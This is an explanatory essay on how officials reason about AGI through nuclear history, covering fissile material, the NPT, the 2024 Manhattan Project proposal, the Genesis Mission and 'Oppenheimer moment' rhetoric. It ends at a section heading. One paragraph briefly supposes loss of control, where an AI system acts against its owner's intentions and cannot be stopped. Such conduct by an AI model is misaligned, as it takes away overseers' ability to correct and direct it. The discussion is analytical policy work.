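# How officials use nuclear history to reason about AGI

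## What a reader needs to know about nuclear history and AI

Officials in Washington, Beijing and the United Nations often reason about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with nuclear weapons. A nuclear analogy is an argument that infers something about AI from its likeness to nuclear weapons, nuclear energy or their history. Most such arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither term has an agreed test, so two officials can both say "AGI" and mean different systems. To judge their arguments, readers need to know roughly how states get nuclear weapons and how companies develop AI models.

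### Why a bomb needs fissile material

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split and release more neutrons, which split further nuclei. In a large enough mass, this chain reaction grows out of control almost instantly. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain the chain reaction. For weapons, this means plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

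Almost no fissile material occurs naturally in usable form. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes have the same chemistry, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. It usually does this by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which raises the concentration of uranium-235 a little. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90 percent or more, though a skilled builder could make a weapon from a large enough amount of uranium enriched above 20 percent.

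Most of the work of enriching uranium for a weapon comes in the early stages. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent uranium-235 the ratio is 19 to one, and at 90 percent it is one to nine. So a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already removed most of the unwanted atoms, and its owner can reconfigure it to enrich uranium to weapons grade. This is why there is interest in breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. Breakout time depends heavily on what the state has already stockpiled.

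Plutonium comes from reactors, where it forms from some of the uranium in the fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium. This is easier than enrichment because it separates one element from another, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

Producing the fissile material for a bomb is expensive and takes years. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, spent most of its money on it. Nuclear Monitor (2008), citing a report by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, describes production as the most difficult step in making a weapon. Large plants are also hard to hide, though some states have managed it. Inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and South Africa admitted in 1993 that it had covertly built six devices and then dismantled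 them, as the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* records.

Analysts can count fissile material, at least roughly. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) puts world stocks in May 2022 at about 1,250 tons of highly enriched uranium, give or take 125, and 550 tons of separated plutonium, give or take 10. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on such counting for its safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

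### From the first test to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States exploded the first nuclear device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. It dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The campaign group ICAN puts the deaths at more than 140,000 in Hiroshima within months and an estimated 74,000 in Nagasaki by the end of the year. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, called for the elimination of atomic weapons and set up a commission to work on the issue. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the commission. The plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. The Soviets tested their own bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly after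 about four years.

Once two rivals had nuclear weapons, strategists turned to deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening to punish it (deterrence by punishment) or to make it fail (deterrence by denial). During the 1960s the superpowers reached mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

Governments meanwhile encouraged civilian uses of nuclear technology. President Eisenhower proposed an agency for its peaceful use in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in July 1957. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952, and France followed in 1960. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. A secret Pentagon memorandum had just named eight countries that would probably be able to produce them within ten years: Canada, China, India,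 Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Chinese leaders still cite their country's bomb project as a forerunner of the "new whole-nation system", China's policy of concentrating state and market resources on strategic technologies.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970 with 46 member states. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had already tested nuclear weapons. The other members agreed not to acquire them and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. All members committed to pursuing disarmament. China and France did not join until 1992.

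Kennedy's prediction did not come true. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the Arms Control Association reports that the IAEA considers nearly 30 capable of developing them. Of the eight countries on the Pentagon's list, only China, India and Israel built nuclear weapons. The others illustrate nuclear latency, which means having the materials and skills to build a weapon without having built one. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the NPT produced, because alliances, American pressure and lack of interest also kept countries from building weapons. The same uncertainty applies to arguments about AI that cite the NPT as proof that controls work.

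### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts with those numbers set more or less at random. The developer runs text through the network in short pieces called tokens, and the network repeatedly predicts the next one. After measuring the error in each prediction, the training program adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

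After being trained on trillions of tokens, the network can write fluent text and solve a fair range of problems, although nobody programmed it with rules for either. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code.

This takes compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which people count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for the main training run is six operations per adjustable number per token. Take an invented and fairly modest model with 100 billion numbers, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

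6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 475 years to perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations, while ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days. This is why developers build enormous data centres, and why governments looking for something physical to control tend to choose chips.

Training, though, produces a file of model weights, the numbers the model has learned, and anyone with access to the file can copy it. At two bytes per number, the invented model's file is 200 gigabytes. It fits on a pocket drive and takes perhaps an hour to copy, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. Whoever has the copy still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download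 and run, and once many people have the file, the developer cannot take it back.

Nuclear secrets also leak, and Soviet spies took many from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. But a thief with a bomb design still has to make the plutonium, while stolen model weights are the finished product. Theft is one form of diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. AI capabilities can also spread through publication, when researchers change jobs, or when rivals work out similar methods themselves.

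Developers are also unsure what they have made, because they train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers instead of specifying its behaviour line by line. Some therefore worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its owner's intentions and the owner cannot reliably stop it. This differs from an accidental nuclear detonation because a warhead has no plans of its own.

### What an analogy does in policy reasoning

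In 1965 Lyndon Johnson's advisers debated what to do about the war South Vietnam was losing, largely by comparing it with other wars. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong reconstructed the debate from documents and interviews. He argues that policymakers use analogies to define a situation, assess the stakes and find a remedy. They also use them to predict whether the remedy will succeed, judge whether it is morally right, and identify its dangers.

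Khong argues that Korea was the comparison that mattered most. The communist North had invaded South Korea in June 1950, and American troops had saved the South. The comparison made Vietnam look like a case of one state attacking another, where a loss would encourage communist aggression elsewhere. Because troops had worked in Korea, sending them to Vietnam looked both right and likely to succeed. Korea also gave reason for caution, because China had entered that war once American forces advanced towards its border. Khong uses the comparison to explain why Johnson chose gradual bombing of the North and a large ground force that stayed in the South, rather than invading the North or pulling out.

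George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought his colleagues were wrong to compare Vietnam with Korea. He preferred the comparison with France, which Vietnamese forces had beaten at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. South Vietnam lacked the fairly stable government and United Nations mandate that South Korea had had, and it also faced an insurgency among its own people. The inference from Korea depended on the war being essentially an invasion from outside, which was at best half true in 1965.

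Khong rejects the objection that officials decide first and pick an analogy afterwards to sell the decision. He argues that Johnson's advisers used the same comparisons in private, and that the Korea analogy helps explain the options they rejected as well as the one they chose. Gavan Duffy was not persuaded and argued for giving more weight to the structures within which the advisers worked. Khong (2002) replied in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options* that Duffy had failed to assess his book by the outcomes it set out to explain.

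Experiments suggest that metaphors have a real but limited effect on which policies people favour. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a description of crime in a city that called crime either a "beast" or a "virus". The "beast" readers leaned more towards law-and-order measures, while the "virus" readers put more emphasis on public-health-style policies. But most people in both groups still favoured law and order, as Matthijs Maas notes in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI review of the comparisons people make for AI.

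### How common the nuclear comparison is

Maas lists 55 such comparisons. Some concern what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien) or how it works (an evolutionary process, autocomplete on steroids). Others concern how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what they can use it for (a judge, a weapon, the new electricity), and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a catastrophic risk). Maas also describes what each comparison emphasises to policymakers. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons emphasises geopolitical impact, development races between states, and global proliferation, while comparing it to electricity emphasises wide use, industrial change and who gets the gains. People who think of AI as a product will turn to product-safety law. Nothing in the nuclear entry would lead an official to think about jobs or biased court decisions, which are AI problems too.

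Maas declines to rank the comparisons, arguing that an analogy can be tenuous or unsuitable for some purpose but is in a sense never "wrong". That seems too lenient when an official uses an analogy to make a prediction, because the prediction can be wrong.

The nuclear comparison appears to be the most common analogy for AI in government. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls it "now ubiquitous" in official rhetoric, policy debates and the media. This is an informed judgement, supported by examples rather than a count. Gibbons thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy, but finds it helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much can depend on one person, such as a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons or a company head who decides to release a model.

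Scholars' use of the comparison is better documented. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or theory. Hatz searched two large citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, and followed up reference lists. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory.

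The 43 fall into four problem areas. One is the early development of the bomb and the first attempts to govern it. Toby Ord takes Soviet spying as a sign that a leading AI project could not keep its key ideas secret for long, and so should not leave safety work until the last moment. A second area is international security, where Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt MAD into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues model a technology race and find that investing in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

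The third area is international institutions and agreements. Many works in this area discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of those dwell on the IAEA's limits as a model. The fourth area, domestic safety regulation, is the most hopeful. Works in it draw on the regulation of nuclear power plants, for example the principle that a developer must show that certain risks stay below a threshold set in advance.

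Hatz acknowledges the commonly cited differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, it develops quickly, private companies lead it, and no event like Hiroshima has brought agreement on its dangers. She still finds the comparison valuable, because much of what scholars get from it does not require the two to be closely alike. Nuclear strategy gives them a vocabulary for rivalry under extreme risk. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests what to avoid, and bold schemes for AI are easier to discuss because serious people once proposed that plan.

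This argument has a lot of merit, but the selection rules favour it. They exclude from the 43 any critic who rejects the comparison without both working through a nuclear case and offering a proposal. Hatz's defence also fits scholars better than officials. A scholar can use the word "deterrence" to think about AI even if bombs and AI models have little in common, but an official who says that a government programme will work for AI because it worked in 1945 is relying on a close resemblance.

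When an official draws a nuclear analogy, it helps to ask three questions. The first is which episode the speaker means, because the secret wartime laboratory, the treaty bargain of 1968 and the stand-off between two armed superpowers suggest quite different policies. The second is what policy the speaker wants, because the same episode can be used to support opposite policies. The Baruch Plan, for example, can be used to argue for a new attempt at international control or to warn against trying. The third is the question Ball asked about Korea: what feature must the old case and the new one share for the conclusion to follow, and do they share it? An argument for controlling AI chips, for instance, depends on chips being roughly as scarce and as easy to account for as plutonium, and it can fail on that point however dangerous AI turns out to be.

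## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI and the 2025 Genesis Mission

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. A year later President Trump compared a new government science programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. The two plans otherwise have little in common. The commission wanted the United States to build AGI before China, while Trump told the Department of Energy to use AI for scientific research.

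### How the wartime project worked

The Manhattan Project began with fear of a rival. In August 1939 Leo Szilard wrote a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". Gibbons recounts that the letter also raised the possibility that Nazi Germany was building them. The army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Groves did not know which way of making fissile material would succeed, so he paid for several at once: three methods of enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors to make plutonium at Hanford, Washington.

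The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. Consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since then, so that is about $36 billion in today's money. The adjusted figure understates the effort, because the economy was much smaller in 1945. Two billion dollars was just under 1 percent of American output that year, and the same share today would be something like $280 billion.

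At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project employed around 125,000 people. Most of them built or ran factories without knowing what the factories were for. Only a handful of members of Congress knew what they were funding, and Harry Truman didn't learn the full story until after he became president in April 1945.

Private companies did much of the Manhattan Project's work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plants and the plutonium, and it was the only customer. After the war, Congress barred private ownership of fissile material in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and did not lift the ban until 1964.

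Groves also knew what he had to deliver, which was a bomb that exploded, and the test in New Mexico showed immediately that he had one.

### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

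The commissioners also recommended that Congress give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress would also direct the secretary of defence to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority ratings in the government's system for defence orders. A supplier must fill a DX-rated order before any order with a lower rating or none.

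Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explained that this would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells, for computing capacity in American data centres, and for industrial transformers. The government could not seize property, but he thought its powers would come close to command and control over whatever the race required, with an open-ended commitment to spend perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

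The commissioners offered very little evidence for a proposal of that size. They found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips. They described China as making rapid advances but "having mixed success". None of this shows that China was racing to build AGI, though one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that it was. Dean Ball could not find the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" anywhere else in the nearly 800-page report, even though one chapter covers AI competition at length. He suspected that some of the authors had inserted the idea to see how people would react.

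Commissioner Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide, said at a hearing on the report that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got to AGI first, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. In February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled Washington with a strong model, he and the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, explained the proposal to Axios. Asked whether DeepSeek's model had made the matter more urgent, Kuiken replied that he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they thought.

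If coming second would be a permanent disaster, a government cannot wait for proof that the other side has started, which answers the complaint about thin evidence. Roosevelt's advisers reasoned in much the same way about Germany, but by the end of 1944 American intelligence officers following the Allied armies had found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and the American monopoly it produced lasted four years.

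One can still defend the 1942 decision based on what people knew then. But Groves worked in secret, so his project was unlikely to provoke the Germans into a race, whereas the commission published its proposal. Chinese leaders who had not decided to race for AGI could see the proposal as a reason to start, and Kuiken's argument does not account for that risk.

The proposal also lacked the clear end point that Groves had. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are two different goals, roughly AGI and superintelligence, and a programme manager could not tell from the definition when the job was done. Dean Ball raised a related objection, asking whether AGI would be more like electricity and computers, which armies depend on for nearly everything but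 nobody thinks of as weapons. If so, the Manhattan Project would be an odd model for developing it.

He also asked whether the government would merge the leading companies and, if so, whose technical approach would win, whether their many foreign employees could stay, and whether the military would let the public use the result. He doubted that the United States would win a government-directed race, since China can build power plants and pool its chips quickly when its leaders decide to. His doubts about whether developers would need $100 billion data centres have held up less well, given what companies have spent since.

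Axios also asked about loss of control. Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." His answer addressed who should own AGI but not whether its owner could control it.

Congress has not created the programme. When the commissioners spoke to Axios, they were still presenting the report to members of Congress, who were busy with the budget. In December 2025, Congress took the much smaller step of directing the Pentagon, through the annual defence authorisation act, to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

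### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration adopted the comparison but not the commission's goal. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to Gibbons. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order Trump signed on 24 November, called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Officials also compared the effort to the Apollo programme, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*.

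Wright's department grew partly out of the Manhattan Project and runs the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Trump ordered him to build a shared platform on which scientists can use the laboratories' supercomputers, federal research data, and AI models trained for particular sciences. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would test hypotheses and run parts of experiments, some in robotic laboratories.

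The order, which does not mention AGI, gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems of national importance, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. He had 270 days to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one of them.

The order creating the Genesis Mission provides no money, since a president cannot appropriate funds. It uses some version of the phrase "subject to available appropriations" seven times. Groves could pay for several routes to the bomb because Congress gave him a huge budget and asked almost no questions. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, has to ask Congress for money in public, and so far it has been reluctant. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, as FedScoop reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official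 emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate committee's draft bill would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, which is what the Manhattan Project spent every two or three weeks on average in today's money.

By late November 2026, about 15 federal agencies had also committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to their models. Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting the mission's impact. Congress had still not passed a budget for the 2027 financial year, so the department was running on 2026 funding under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

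In its first year, the Genesis Mission supported many small efforts. In July, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reported nearly 300 chosen projects across all 50 states. By October the total was 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The awards are for using AI in science, not for building superintelligence in the usual sense, though the second title could suggest otherwise. Trump had proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI only weeks before that announcement.

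Gil's stated aim is to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade. That may be a good aim, but it does not depend on beating a rival to one invention, and no single test could confirm success as the Trinity test did for the bomb. A crash programme accepts a lot of waste to finish one job quickly and then ends, whereas Genesis has hundreds of jobs, ten years and a tight budget. It looks more like a large research-funding programme with unusually good computers. Readers can learn from the Manhattan Project comparison how important the administration considers Genesis, but fairly little about how it works.

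### Who owns, pays, publishes and stops

Private commercial activity also limits both comparisons. Several companies were already building frontier models with their own money and selling them to customers when the commission reported, whereas no company was selling atomic bombs when Groves took over the Manhattan Project.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had made this point weeks earlier in a speech at the National Defense University in October 2024. He said AI differed from earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons, because it develops unusually fast, experts disagree unusually widely about where it is going, and "private companies are leading the development of AI, not the government." For most of the past 80 years, he said, public money and research had started the big technological leaps, from nuclear physics to the internet. The Pentagon and other agencies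 also funded a large share of AI work in the twentieth century, but companies had driven much of the past decade's progress.

The clearest difference is ownership. The government owned the first bombs, and DuPont had no claim on the plutonium it made. A frontier model belongs to the company that trained it, and an agency that wants to use the model has to reach an agreement with that company. Even in Genesis, a government programme, the teams that win awards typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

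Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. That is about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation, and between two and three times its cost as a share of the economy. Not all of the money goes to AI, and some of what does will serve existing products, so the total is not the cost of an AGI programme. It is still far more than anything Congress has offered.

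The whole nuclear arms race is a fairer comparison than the first bomb alone. In a *Financial Times* column in autumn 2026, the economic historian Adam Tooze cited a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. That averages about $200 billion a year in today's money, less than a third of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

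Sullivan was glad that taxpayers did not have to pay the whole bill, but Tooze worried about the consequences of private funding. He argued that technology companies at first paid for AI with their own cash but came to depend on Wall Street as the spending race intensified. The leading figures in AI are now businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, he said, whereas the Manhattan Project was led by scientists, soldiers and civil servants. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of catastrophe and called for a slower pace, he noted, people immediately suspected them of wanting regulation that would protect their market position.

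Tooze conceded that money also played a part in the nuclear case. Much of the $5.5 trillion went to contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed. But that came later. When some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, their colleagues could check the calculations without wondering which company's shares would benefit from the warning.

During the war, the army decided what physicists could publish, and after Hiroshima it released an official account that set the limits of what they could discuss. AI companies now decide for themselves whether to publish a method, sell access to a model or release its weights. Gibbons points out that their business depends on spreading the technology quickly, whereas nuclear states work hard to keep their weapons in their own custody. A government that wanted AGI research to be as secret as the work at Los Alamos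 would have to ask companies to give up much of their income.

Stopping AGI development is harder still, because each company can halt only its own work, whereas Roosevelt or Truman could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order. In October 2026 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether he would press a button that paused every developer at once. He answered in part that "we'll need things like antitrust exemptions" before talks about a pause could begin. Peggy Noonan quoted the exchange in her *Wall Street Journal* column that month and called Altman "a lawyered-up billionaire". Mint republished the column as *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*. Altman's answer was evasive, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may indeed be breaking competition law, so even companies that wanted to stop together might need the government's permission.

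Noonan argues more broadly that the two undertakings are "polar opposites" in the most important respect. The government started the bomb project, oversaw it and controlled the technology afterwards, while AI was private from the start and had no public oversight. Altman has helped to blur this difference by applying the name to a private venture. In 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI with about 50 leading researchers, according to *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), a Chinese summary of the column.

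Noonan is right about who was in charge, but she makes the wartime arrangement sound more accountable than it was. Voters did not know the bomb existed, and almost none of their representatives did. A few officials and soldiers decided how to build it and where to drop it. Government ownership gave the public no say at the time, but it did put the decisions in the hands of people who answered to an elected president, and Gibbons is right that company heads have no such mandate.

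### Could the government still take over?

However, private control lasts only as long as the government allows it. Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and Apollo "were all contracts with industry", and that an AGI project would have to work through contracts too. He was right that companies did much of the work. But a government could go further and direct companies through priority orders such as the DX rating, or even nationalise them.

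Each of these would give officials some of the authority Groves had. Contracts are the easiest, but their terms depend on bargaining power. DuPont had no other buyer for plutonium and accepted a one-dollar fee during the war. An AI company with many paying customers can turn down conditions it dislikes or charge a high price to accept them. A DX rating would give the government first claim on chips and computing time, but it would not give officials a company's model weights or a say in when the company releases a model.

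Nationalisation would transfer the weights and the data centres to the government. It would need approval from Congress, or at least a president willing to risk a court challenge. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The government would also need the researchers to stay. Many people went to Los Alamos because they were afraid of Hitler, and today's engineers may not be as willing to work for the Pentagon.

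The Manhattan Project's success in 1945 is weak evidence that a similar project for AGI would work, because private companies are developing AI, though this difference doesn't rule such a project out. The wartime government built an industry that it owned from the beginning. A government that wanted the same control over AI would first have to take it from some of the richest companies in the world, and the Manhattan Project doesn't show how to do that. The commission left those details to the executive branch.

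The Trump administration has shown little interest in trying. Tooze observed that the Manhattan Project was a model of government-led industrial policy, run by experts, and that the Trump administration and Musk strongly oppose the system of state-funded science that grew out of it. Trump used other historical comparisons when he defended AI against its critics in September 2026. In a post quoted by Townhall, he wrote that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet, itself", and that he was not going to stifle its growth. He left any restraint of AI to the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies.

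The comparisons to the Industrial Revolution and the internet fit Trump's policy better than the nuclear comparison in his executive order. Private firms drove the Industrial Revolution and built most of the internet people use, although the government funded its beginnings. Someone reasoning from those examples will expect companies to lead and the state to step in when they break the law. Trump still kept the nuclear comparison's idea of a race with a winner, writing in the same post, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" That idea makes sense for a race to a decisive weapon, but it is much harder to say who won the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain and made many other countries rich.

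## The "Oppenheimer moment" in speeches and disputes since 2023

While the commission and Trump compared one programme with another, other officials compare a choice someone faces now with one faced by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos. The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" caught on in July 2023, when Christopher Nolan's film about him opened. Gardels writes in *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI* that Nolan said he had spoken to AI scientists who were having one, meaning that they feared what their creation might destroy. Some people were already comparing Sam Altman with Oppenheimer.

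Speakers have since used the phrase to argue for at least three lessons: that people should restrain a dangerous technology before it spreads, that a democracy should hurry to build it first, and that elected leaders, not inventors, decide how to use it. If the Pentagon asked an engineer at an AI company to help with a weapon, she would hold out for rules under the first lesson, get to work under the second, and do what the government asks under the third.

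### Restraint, and what the scientists did in 1945

Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, brought the phrase into diplomacy. In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Delegations from 144 states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*. Schallenberg told them that this was "the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation" and called for international rules to keep humans in control of life-and-death decisions. He also said the "preventative window" was closing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*. The organisers repeated the Oppenheimer phrase in their closing summary, which Dawn quoted.

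Schallenberg was talking about drones that pick their own targets, which don't require general intelligence. But people who worry about AGI reason in the same way. Senator Edward Markey, for example, argued in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* that the United States had ignored Oppenheimer's warnings after the war and "fired the starting gun" for an arms race. He wanted Congress to regulate AI companies, ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, and stay open to working with adversaries.

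In October 2025 Michael Klare, a professor emeritus of peace studies, used the phrase to criticize President Trump. *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* (Klare, 2025) defines an Oppenheimer moment as one when senior officials unleash a possibly cataclysmic technology without knowing the consequences or first adopting rigorous safeguards. Klare thought Trump had done this in July 2025 by releasing the AI Action Plan, a blueprint for winning the AI race mainly by removing obstacles to American companies.

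Markey's Oppenheimer is a prophet whom the government ignored, while Klare's is the official who went ahead. Both men existed, a few years apart.

Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for building the bomb. On 11 June, a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, sent the government a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. They argued that other countries would have their own bombs within a few years, however well the United States guarded its secrets. They believed that only an international agreement could provide lasting protection, and that using the bomb without warning would make one hard to reach. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries.

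Oppenheimer disagreed. He was one of four physicists advising the government on the question as a panel. On 16 June they reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand.

In July Leo Szilard, who had drafted the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, gathered about 70 signatures in Chicago for a petition. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. General Groves held it for about a week before passing it to the War Department, and Truman never saw it.

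Oppenheimer, whose name now stands for restraint, supported the attack on Hiroshima, while Franck, Szilard and their colleagues argued for restraint. Yet even among the Chicago scientists, only about one in eight of the 150 polled in July 1945 wanted to keep the bomb out of the war entirely. The most popular option, with 46 percent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Klare's statement that many atomic scientists opposed using the bomb on Japan is true but leaves this out.

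His point about momentum is better supported. Oppenheimer later testified that Los Alamos never worked harder than after the German surrender. Joseph Rotblat, who had left a few months earlier once he knew that Germany had no bomb, was the only scientist to resign on ethical grounds, according to Common Dreams. A project started to guard against a rival can continue after the rival has dropped out, and companies that say they are building AGI only because others are should probably take that seriously.

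Klare's comparison of the decisions is weaker. Trump's counterpart in 1945 is Truman, who had the authority to decide, rather than Oppenheimer, who gave advice. A president can also withdraw an action plan, whereas nobody could undo the bombing of Hiroshima. Trump had rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, as Klare describes, and the next president could restore something like it. Klare writes that Trump removed "all restraints" on AI, but the plan called for government testing of frontier models for national-security risks.

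Schallenberg's use of the phrase fits the Oppenheimer of 1946 much better. By then Oppenheimer was campaigning for international control, and he largely wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, as Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* notes. That report became the basis of the Baruch Plan. There was an opportunity for international control, but the attempt failed even when only one country had the weapon. Several countries are already developing autonomous weapons, so Schallenberg has to persuade more governments than Oppenheimer did.

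The latest version of the restraint lesson concerns scientists rather than ministers. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, December 2026) concluded from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and a moral and political responsibility to match. The responsibility is easier to show than the influence, at least during the war. The dissenters had more success afterwards, when they could speak in public. In November 1945 Manhattan Project veterans founded what became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Their lobbying helped to defeat a bill that would have given the army a large role in peacetime atomic research, and Congress created a civilian commission instead.

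### Karp's case for building first

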